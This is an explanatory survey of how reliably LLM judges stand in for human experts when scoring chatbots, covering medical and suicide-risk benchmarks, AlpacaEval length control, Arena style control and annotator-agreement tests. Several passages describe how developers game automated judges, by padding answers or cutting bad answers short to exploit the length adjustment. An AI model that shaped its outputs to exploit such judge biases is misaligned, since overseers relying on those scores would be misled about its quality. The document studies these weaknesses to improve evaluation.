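The judge ranked the two sources in the same order as the professionals, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.86 on the four scaled qualities. Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge can reliably stand in for professionals when comparing systems. Two sources are weak support for that conclusion, since a coin flip would order them correctly half the time. The correlations must pool the replies from both sources, because the judge gave all ten GPT-5.2 replies the same score on one quality. A large gap between the sources' scores can then produce a high correlation even if the judge can't distinguish one GPT-5.2 reply from another.

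The extra 0.4 points of inflation for GPT-5.2 could come from the judge favoring a model from its own developer. The judge could also be favoring longer replies. In the larger set from which the ten moments were drawn, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' averaged 30. The professionals may have favored longer replies too. A therapist in a room with a client can say "mm" and wait, but this looks like a poor reply in writing.

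### When inflation matters

A judge that inflates every system's scores by the same amount has a severity bias in the lenient direction. This causes problems wherever the absolute scores matter.

In Kamber's data, the professionals and the LLM judge rank the sources of replies identically, but their scores differ enough to change which sources meet a pass mark. If a clinic required an average of at least 4 out of 7, the therapists' replies would fail on the professionals' scores (3.52) and pass on the judge's (4.47). With a pass mark of 6, GPT-5.2's replies would also fail with the professionals and pass with the judge.

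Inflation also distorts comparisons between qualities. Badawi's specialists rated the systems almost equally on informativeness and empathy, at 3.95 and 3.96, while GPT-4o gave them 4.41 and 4.78. A developer with only the judge's scores would conclude that the systems were better at empathy than at giving information, and might focus on improving the wrong quality.

On guidance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated answers about 0.25 points higher than the specialists did, and GPT-4o rated them about 0.77 points higher. If a benchmark switched its judge from Claude to GPT-4o between two releases, guidance scores would rise by roughly half a point even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

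Rankings become less reliable when scores approach the top of the scale. In Badawi's study, GPT-4o gave the three best models overall averages of 4.97, 4.96 and 4.95, while the specialists' averages for them ranged from 4.63 to 4.76. In Kamber's study, the judge gave every GPT-5.2 reply a perfect 7 for avoiding anything counterproductive, while the professionals' average was 5.10. If a later version of the system made fewer counterproductive mistakes, this judge could not score it higher.

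LLM judges can also inflate some systems' scores more than others', an interaction that can change the systems' ranking. Badawi's specialists gave LLaMA-3.1-8B an average of 4.54 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.18. The four judges inflated LLaMA's average by 0.20 and Haiku's by 0.62, which moved Haiku from seventh place to fourth. All four scored Haiku higher than LLaMA, including the three that don't come from Anthropic, so judges' preference for their own model family doesn't explain the reversal. Averaging the judges' scores did not correct the error because all four shared it.

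### Suicide-risk conversations

Judges don't always rate too generously. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the judge for VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Language models played the users in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Three licensed clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human care. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant.

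Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o as the judge and the clinicians' majority rating. Three other judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. As with MT-Bench, matching a majority rating is easier than matching individual raters. Adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater gave an alpha of 0.76, so it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another.

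The six VERA-MH clinicians were an unusually uniform group. All of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and they trained together and received feedback between batches. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the judge's prompt contained the same items and instructions. HealthBench's more varied physicians agreed far less. The VERA-MH result shows that a judge can follow a detailed form as well as trained clinicians do, but clinicians elsewhere might want a different form.

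Across 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians' ratings, GPT-4o missed a high potential for harm 61 times and reported one that the clinician did not 53 times. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rates. The clinicians gave the worst rating 23.9% of the time and GPT-4o 21.8%, so a benchmark that reports only the overall rate of harmful behaviour would give nearly the same result with either rater.

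The judges' errors don't cancel out when the goal is to find the particular conversations that went wrong. Depending on the judge, 15% to 23% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated as potentially harmful got a milder rating from the judge. A company that used the judge to screen conversations would miss those cases, even if the judge's overall rate was accurate.

Whether GPT-4o was harsher or more lenient than the clinicians' majority also varied by dimension. On whether chatbots guided users to human care, about ten of its ratings were more severe and about four were less severe. On whether they confirmed the risk, about five were more severe and about eight were less severe. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they held up in a larger sample, a chatbot that never asks about suicidal thoughts would look safer than it is, and the overall average would not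 show the error.

In about 46 of the 232 disagreements between the judge and a clinician (about 20%), the judge saw a high potential for harm where the clinician saw best practice. Clinicians disagreed with one another in this way more often, in 27.5% of their disagreements, so the rating form is a more likely cause than a failure of the judge. One item on the form can decide the whole rating, so two raters who differ on a single question can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

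Bentley and colleagues found no strong sign of self-preference. When GPT-4o judged conversations in which GPT-4o was also the chatbot, its alpha with the clinicians' majority was 0.92, compared with 0.71 for Gemini 3's conversations. A judge that excused its own model's failures would agree with clinicians less on those conversations. GPT-4o's conversations were probably easier to rate, since the clinicians also agreed most about them. With only 30 conversations per chatbot, a modest bias could still go unnoticed. Bentley and colleagues call the evidence mixed and advise against using a model as the only judge of its own conversations.

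### The same verdict for different reasons

An LLM judge that gives the right verdict may still have noticed something different from the specialist. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined this for judgments of whether a medical chatbot's reply leaves out anything a patient needs to know. It used 540 replies on which clinicians had marked harmful omissions, plus 1,281 conversations from HealthBench. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini.

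The judges were poor at telling complete replies from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, a clinic would have to send 90% to 92% of all replies to a clinician, so the judges would save almost no work.

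Adding scored examples to the prompt made judges flag many more replies as incomplete, but mostly didn't make them better at telling complete replies from incomplete ones. On HealthBench, Llama with a three-point scale caught 47% of the incomplete replies with examples, up from 4% without them. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with the same change, and no judge did better than the 0.66 that GPT-5 Mini had reached without examples.

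The team then compared the omissions that the judge and the clinician each named in replies they had both called incomplete.

| Omissions named by the judge and the clinician | Share of 8,725 shared verdicts |
|---|---|
| Same main concern | 24.6% |
| Partial overlap | 45.2% |
| Entirely different | 30.2% |

One reply was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The LLM judge's critique was that it didn't list warning signs that mean the user should stop, or conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make lifting unsafe.

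The judges were again sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. When a judge passed a reply that the clinician had failed, it had usually missed the omission. Its reason for failing a reply that the clinician had passed was most often something the clinician considered optional.

The 24.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two clinicians would name the same omission. Someone who has found one serious gap may not list the others, and physicians disagree considerably about HealthBench replies. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also made the comparison, using a small set of examples labelled by two of the researchers. The HealthBench verdicts come from clinicians only indirectly. GPT-4.1 checked each reply against physician-written criteria, and the team counted a reply as complete if it met at least 75% of them.

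When the judges received those same criteria as a checklist, their AUC on HealthBench rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues exclude this result as circular because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklist to produce the labels. The result still shows that models largely agree with one another on whether a reply meets a stated criterion. Together with the high agreement on VERA-MH, this suggests that judges find it harder to work out which criteria a specialist would use than to check whether a reply meets them.

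The explanations that Szymanski and colleagues collected suggest some of what an LLM judge may miss. Psychologists and dietitians objected to replies that could do harm, such as one that told the user what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and repeated details from the prompt or the replies. It also tended to consider longer, more detailed replies clearer, whereas one psychologist preferred a short reply about obsessive-compulsive disorder because too much information might worry the reader. However, GPT-4 explained its choices only after making them, so its explanations may not reflect why it made them.

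Even when an LLM judge and a clinician agree on every verdict, differences in their reasons can cause harm. Suppose a developer uses the judge's verdicts to revise the chatbot's advice on lifting weights. The new reply mentions preeclampsia and lists the warning signs, so the judge now rates it complete. The clinician would fail it again because it still doesn't tell the user to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen.

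## What public leaderboards and published benchmarks reveal

Public leaderboards also influence how developers revise their chatbots, so biased ratings can affect future models as well as the ranking of current ones. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, while AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge. Longer answers did better on both leaderboards, and both introduced a statistical adjustment for length in 2024.

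### Where the ratings come from

Chen and colleagues explain that visitors to Chatbot Arena can continue the conversation with two anonymous models before voting, and see the models' names only afterwards. Voters therefore rate conversations they took part in, but anyone can vote, even without knowing the subject.

Some visitors try to get around the anonymity by asking the models who they are. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a language model flags these conversations and the site discards the votes from them, which make up less than 4% of the total. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes. The site, now called Arena, reports over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users in 2026.

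*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval scores a model. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer a fixed set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo sees the two answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

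AlpacaEval did not control for length at first because people in its data showed a preference for long answers similar to the LLM judge's. This became a problem when developers started competing on the leaderboard, since they could raise their scores by making their models write more.

Dubois and colleagues showed that a model's win rate could be changed easily by changing only its instructions. Compared with its own standard answers, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% with its standard prompt to 24.4% when asked for detail. Some of these gains may be deserved, because asking for detail can add useful content as well as words.

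### Length control on AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x], where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here m is the tested model and b is the baseline. The first term is the difference in their general strength. In the second term, Δ is how much longer m's answer is than b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is how strongly length affects m's chance of winning. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less once an answer is much longer. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values let difficulty affect each model differently.

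Setting Δ to zero removes the length term and leaves

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x].

For example, suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ_m is 1 and the difficulty term is zero. When m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the judge prefers m with probability σ(0.36), or 59%. At equal length the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so m wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

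The method lets developers cheat in a new way, by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaving its best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the bad results to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on large values of φ_m, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still over three times the raw rate.

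The adjustment changed the March 2024 leaderboard considerably.

| Model | Average length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 1.23 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |
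| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

The last two are open models. Dubois and colleagues say the results fit the hypothesis that developers of such models exploited the judge's length bias.

Length control also made scores less sensitive to instructions about length, though more for some models than others. The next table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest win rates under the concise, standard and detailed prompts.

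| Model | Gap in raw win rate | Gap after length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 points | 12.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 points | 6.2 points |

Dubois and colleagues report that sensitivity fell from about 25% to 10%, but they measure it by dividing the spread of each model's scores by its average score. Length control raised most of these averages, which makes the same spread look smaller. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 could still gain about 12 percentage points from a change of prompt.

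### Style control on Arena

Arena's team had a similar puzzle in 2024, when the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude models surprisingly low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry model: length, headers, bold text and lists. The model becomes

P(A beats B) = σ[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄],

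where β is a model's strength, each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ measures how much voters respond to that feature. For length,

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which the team then rescales so that it can compare the four γ values. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Sorting models by β ranks them as if every pair of answers had the same style.

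Length had by far the largest coefficient. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with ChatGPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third.

Arena estimates one length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. If a model writes longer answers than the baseline, its AlpacaEval score therefore falls more when the judge responds strongly to the extra length, whether that length is padding or useful explanation.

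### Whether length is part of quality

In the rice example from the first section, explaining why reheating doesn't make the rice safe makes a reply better but also longer. If a model's longer answers are usually the ones with such explanations, the regression attributes part of the explanations' value to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes points that the model earned. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

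LMArena added emoji counts and five levels of sentiment to the style features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but it cautions that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

Dubois and colleagues' main argument for length control is that it brought AlpacaEval closer to human preferences. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking was not adjusted for length at the time. If Arena voters had liked length as much as AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have lowered the correlation. The result therefore suggests that the judge valued length more than voters did, but it doesn't show that length has no value.

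It also provides little evidence about specialists. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study rated longer answers as more complete, while one psychologist in Szymanski's study preferred a short reply that wouldn't worry the reader, so a single length correction can't suit both. Arena found that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025.

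*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be, so benchmarks should state a length in the instruction. The paper's own model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. Stating a length makes the comparison fairer but, like any fixed limit, doesn't test how well a chatbot chooses a length itself.

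Publishing both rankings seems most sensible. The raw ranking shows which answers people chose, and the adjusted one estimates which they would have chosen if the answers had looked alike. Developers can compare the two to see how much a model's rank depends on style.

### Arena's expert category and newer corrections

Arena still uses style control in 2026, according to its *FAQ*. AlpacaEval is more dated because it compares models with GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023. A current model would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo on most of AlpacaEval's fairly simple instructions, which leaves little room to separate the best models.

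In November 2025, Arena launched an Expert leaderboard. According to the changelog, it covers the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity, and eight other leaderboards group prompts by occupation, including medicine and law. On its help page (2026), Arena instead attributes the Expert prompts to "expert contributors". People who write such prompts may well know the subject, but selecting difficult prompts is different from recruiting physicians to rate medical answers.

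The Expert ranking does differ from the general one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the two in December 2025 with style control on.

| Model | General score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, the two models are almost even on general prompts, but Opus would win about 65% of decisive votes on Expert prompts. LMArena attributes the difference to experts' higher standards. The prompts could equally explain it, since a model that is better at hard questions would do better on them regardless of who voted. To test which explanation is right, specialists and ordinary visitors would have to vote on the same answers. Scale's rival leaderboard does record its users' professions, and *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that profession affects which models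 they prefer.

Arena also corrects for two biases in a new kind of vote. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. In May 2026, Arena added a feature to its Bradley-Terry model for each bias. The second bias resembles family preference in LLM judges, though people may prefer a reply that continues in the style they have been reading.

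These corrections can't stop developers from building models to please voters. Style control adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure, so developers can still gain from any other habit that voters like. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version of the model and tightened its rules.

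### Which judges published benchmarks use

Two reviews of medical research show that LLM judges have become common and that researchers rarely test them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) found 134 studies that used an LLM judge, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar et al., 2026) searched different databases and included 49 studies. Both reviews cover dialogue as well as other tasks, such as summarizing patient notes.

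| Judge's model family | Share of the 134 studies | Share of the 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and related models | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Google | 26.1% | 8.2% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 20.1% | 12.2% |
| Meta's Llama | 18.7% | 16.3% |

The shares in the larger review add up to more than 100% because many studies used several model families. Even so, only 18 of its 134 studies combined several judgments into one verdict. In the smaller review, 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models.

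Both reviews warn that a judge may miss errors that its own model family tends to make. The shares in the table can't show how often judges grade answers from their own family, because that also depends on which models each study tested. But it does happen on prominent benchmarks: GPT-4 scored its own answers on MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 grades OpenAI's models on HealthBench, and AlpacaEval's judge compares every model with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

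### How often researchers check the judge

In the smaller review, 36 of the 49 studies reported no bias testing. Three tested position bias, two tested self-preference and one tested length bias. None tested whether formatting affected the verdict or whether the judge was too strict or lenient. The larger review found that 8 of 134 studies used calibration, a category that includes showing responses in both orders and checking for length bias or self-preference.

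Human checks were more common but usually small.

| Human experts involved | Studies, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

These counts show how many experts took part, but not how researchers recruited them or what training they had. A reader needs that information to know whose standard the judge is supposed to match. According to the larger review, some papers incompletely describe their human reference standards, rubrics, judge prompts and validation samples.

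When studies did compare judges with experts, the two often agreed well. The larger review reports a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies, a median kappa of 0.78 across 10 and a median correlation of 0.69 across 13. These figures come from at most 36 of its 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish the comparison.

The choice of reference label can also change the result. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first standard is easier to meet when experts disagree, because the judge can match any of them. In another study, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the rest.

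### What these patterns can't establish

The widespread use of OpenAI judges doesn't show that published scores favour OpenAI's models. Researchers may choose these judges out of familiarity, and a judge may favour models from its own family on one task but not another. Testing for this bias would require a second judge from another developer to grade the same answers.

Comparisons between studies have the same weakness. The larger review observes that panels of several judges had some of the highest agreement with experts, and suggests that combining judges reduces individual biases. But the panel with the highest agreement, 96%, scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, while the 73% figure came from a study of mental health counselling. The panel may have done better because its task was easier. The review says that, to its authors' knowledge, no large controlled study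 has varied the type of judge, the prompt or the reference material while keeping the clinical task the same.

In a small comparison on AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues had three judges rate the same four models against GPT-4 Turbo. A win rate below 50% means the judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo overall.

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
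|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so GPT-4 Turbo's first place doesn't depend on its being the judge. Mistral Large scored itself about 15 points higher than the other two judges did on average. It also scored the three other tested models 6 to 11 points higher, so much of its apparent self-preference comes from scoring every model closer to the baseline. The order might have changed if the other models' scores had been closer to Mistral Large's. The GPT-4 Turbo judge put Mistral Large only 2.5 points ahead of the older GPT-4, while Mistral Large put its own lead at 11.2.

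## Testing whether a judge can stand in for human annotators

Most medical studies that use an LLM judge compare it with at least one human expert. How much such a comparison proves depends on what the researchers count as agreement and how they collected the human labels.

### Items, rankings and score levels

Suppose people score chatbots A and B from 1 to 10 on their answers to the same four questions, and three judges score the same answers.

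| Rater | Scores for A | Scores for B | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Lenient judge | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Scrambled judge | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 3, 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Near-miss judge | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 4, 6, 9 | 4.75 | 5.0 |

The lenient judge ranks the chatbots correctly but inflates both averages. The scrambled judge reproduces both averages exactly but gives its highest scores to the answers people liked least, so it would be useless for finding bad answers. The near-miss judge's scores are always within a point of people's scores, but it ranks B first because its errors all favour B.

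The check therefore has to match how the judge will be used. Screening conversations requires agreement with human annotators on individual items, ranking systems on a leaderboard requires the right order, and applying a pass mark requires the right average scores.

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends checking whether a judge repeats its scores on the same output, measuring its chance-corrected agreement with human experts, and comparing several judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). Repeat runs can show that a judge is inconsistent, but not that it is unbiased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that some were highly consistent but had a position bias.

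### When almost every label is the same

Google's guidance also warns that a lenient judge can look accurate if most outputs in the test set are acceptable. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that percent agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 points for every judge.

But kappa becomes unstable when one label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 2 of 100 replies as unsafe. If they flag one reply in common, they agree on 98 replies and kappa is 0.49. If they flag none in common, they still agree on 96, but kappa falls to −0.02. Gwet's AC1 statistic avoids such jumps. It uses the same formula as kappa but, for two labels, sets the agreement expected by chance to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two raters flag. As labels become more lopsided, kappa's expected agreement approaches 100% and AC1's approaches zero. In the example,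 AC1 is 0.98 with one flagged reply in common and 0.96 with none.

AC1 is therefore a steadier summary of how often raters disagree, but it can be high even if they never flag the same reply. Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *DyMT-ESB*, with a benchmark that tests whether chatbots endorse social stereotypes over several turns. Three of the researchers and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 125 replies as biased or unbiased. The judge matched the human majority on 79% of replies, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.70.

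These three figures imply that the judge and the majority agreed that roughly 10 replies were biased and disagreed on 26 others. Most of the agreement behind the 0.70 is about unbiased replies, although the benchmark is meant to count biased ones. When one label is rare, researchers should report AC1 alongside kappa, and also how often the judge and the annotators agree on that label.

### The alternative annotator test

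None of these statistics tells a researcher how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a pass-or-fail test that compares the judge with each human annotator. They recommend at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the judge, and how many chose the same label as the annotator left out. The one with more matches wins the item, and equal counts are a tie.
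3. Calculate the share of items that the judge wins or ties, ρ(judge), and the share that the annotator wins or ties, ρ(annotator).
4. Test whether ρ(judge) > ρ(annotator) − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and easier the judge is to use.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo mark 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. All three agree on 70, but the judge gives the opposite label on 16 of those. On each of the other 30, one annotator disagrees with the other two.

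With three annotators and two labels, the judge or an annotator can win an item in only two cases. If the judge contradicts all three annotators, each of them wins the item when left out. If the judge agrees with a majority of two, it beats the third annotator and ties with the other two. If it agrees with the minority annotator instead, it ties with all three, so the test doesn't penalize the judge for this.

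| Left out | Annotator wins | Judge wins | Ties | ρ(annotator) | ρ(judge) | p-value with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 3 | 81 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.049 |
| Ben | 16 | 8 | 76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Cleo | 16 | 14 | 70 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.0007 |

The p-values come from a paired t-test. For Ana, the average difference is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.042, so t = (0.13 − 0.20) / 0.042 = −1.67. The correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, respectively. The judge beats Cleo and Ben but not Ana, and two out of three is enough to pass.

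This judge passes even though it did worse than every annotator and contradicted a unanimous panel on 16 replies. If those were all unsafe replies that it called safe, it would be unsuitable for safety screening. With ε = 0.1, it would not have beaten any of the three annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge thus gets the most leeway when it replaces the most expensive annotators, such as physicians. But mistakes about medical advice can have serious consequences, and Calderon and colleagues say researchers may also consider the consequences of mistakes when choosing ε.

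### What the test found

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. On the tenth, MT-Bench, no model beat any of the three experts with the standard prompt. But the MT-Bench items had only about two annotators each, so usually just one was left for comparison. With so little data, a judge can fail the test even if it is good enough.

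Results also varied between qualities within a dataset. On ratings of the emotional support that language models offer queer youth, GPT-4o passed overall. But on four of the ten qualities, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context, none of the six models passed. A benchmark that reports several qualities should therefore test its judge on each of them.

In one case, the test favoured a judge that did poorly on other measures. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the small model Mistral-v3 had the highest average ρ(judge), 0.62, although the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12. Most of its advantage came from ratings of summaries' consistency with their sources. People gave 89% of summaries a 5 out of 5 for consistency, and Mistral was the only model that gave top scores about as often. A judge can do well on such data without recognizing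 the few bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

Careless annotators can also help a judge pass the test, because they are easier to match or beat. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed, and to use a smaller ε if agreement was low.

### Annotators who don't share items

In crowdsourced benchmarks, each person may rate only a few conversations, so there is no stable group of annotators to leave out one at a time. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier test. Its version of the test ignores who gave each label and checks whether the judge preserves the agreement between people.

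Each round draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human labels for each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. The judge passes if

alpha(mixed) − alpha(human) + 0.1 × (1 − alpha(human))

is above zero in at least 95% of rounds. The last term is the allowance, which depends on how much people disagree. If their alpha is 0.5, the judge may lower it by up to 0.05, but if it is 0.9, only by 0.01.

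In simulations with 200 items, the test passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and less than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, it still passed 88% of the better judges. It also gave a better trade-off than the original test when the same simulated annotators labelled every item.

With real data and step-by-step reasoning, 18 judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). The figure rose to 95 (47.3%) when Omar and colleagues counted a judge's best result from up to five prompting methods. Some of that increase may be luck, since each extra method gives a judge another chance to pass.

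The allowance makes the test less reliable when people barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref, the dataset Jha used to compare experts with crowdworkers, has a human alpha of 0.28, just above this minimum. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while swapping in GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

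Higher agreement can still reflect a bias that the judge and the annotators share, or hide a difference between groups. In another simulation, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, even though the smaller group had different standards. If the judge should match both groups, researchers can run the test on each separately, but this takes at least three labels per item from each group. MultiPref has only two experts and two crowdworkers per item, so it can't show whether a judge could replace either group.

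### Items with more than one defensible rating

Both tests treat a person's label as that person's view, but someone who has to answer yes or no may consider both answers reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call tasks that allow this indeterminate. They distinguish a forced choice from a response set, in which the annotator selects every reasonable answer.

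Consider whether a chatbot's reply is dismissive. Suppose 30% of annotators would accept only "yes", 20% only "no", and 50% either. If nobody makes a mistake,

share who answer yes = 0.30 + 0.50 × P(yes | either is acceptable).

If people who accept either answer choose "yes" 80% of the time, 70% of all annotators say yes. If they choose it 20% of the time, only 40% do. The majority label changes from yes to no, although each annotator's opinion of the reply is the same in both cases.

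Forcing annotators to choose one answer when two are right can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose annotators must label 100 replies yes or no, and both labels are right for 40 of them. The annotators always say yes to those 40. One judge labels the other 60 correctly but says no to the 40, so it matches the annotators 60% of the time. A second judge says yes to the 40 but gets 10 of the other 60 wrong, so it matches them 90%. A standard agreement check favours the second judge, even though only that judge made mistakes.

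Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with standard methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for indeterminacy, which occurs when more than one answer is reasonable. That result comes from one toxicity dataset, but the problem probably affects judgments of dialogue quality too. HealthBench's physicians, for example, disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context. Researchers can let annotators select all reasonable answers, or add a "maybe" option and tell them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

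### Dialogues with known outcomes

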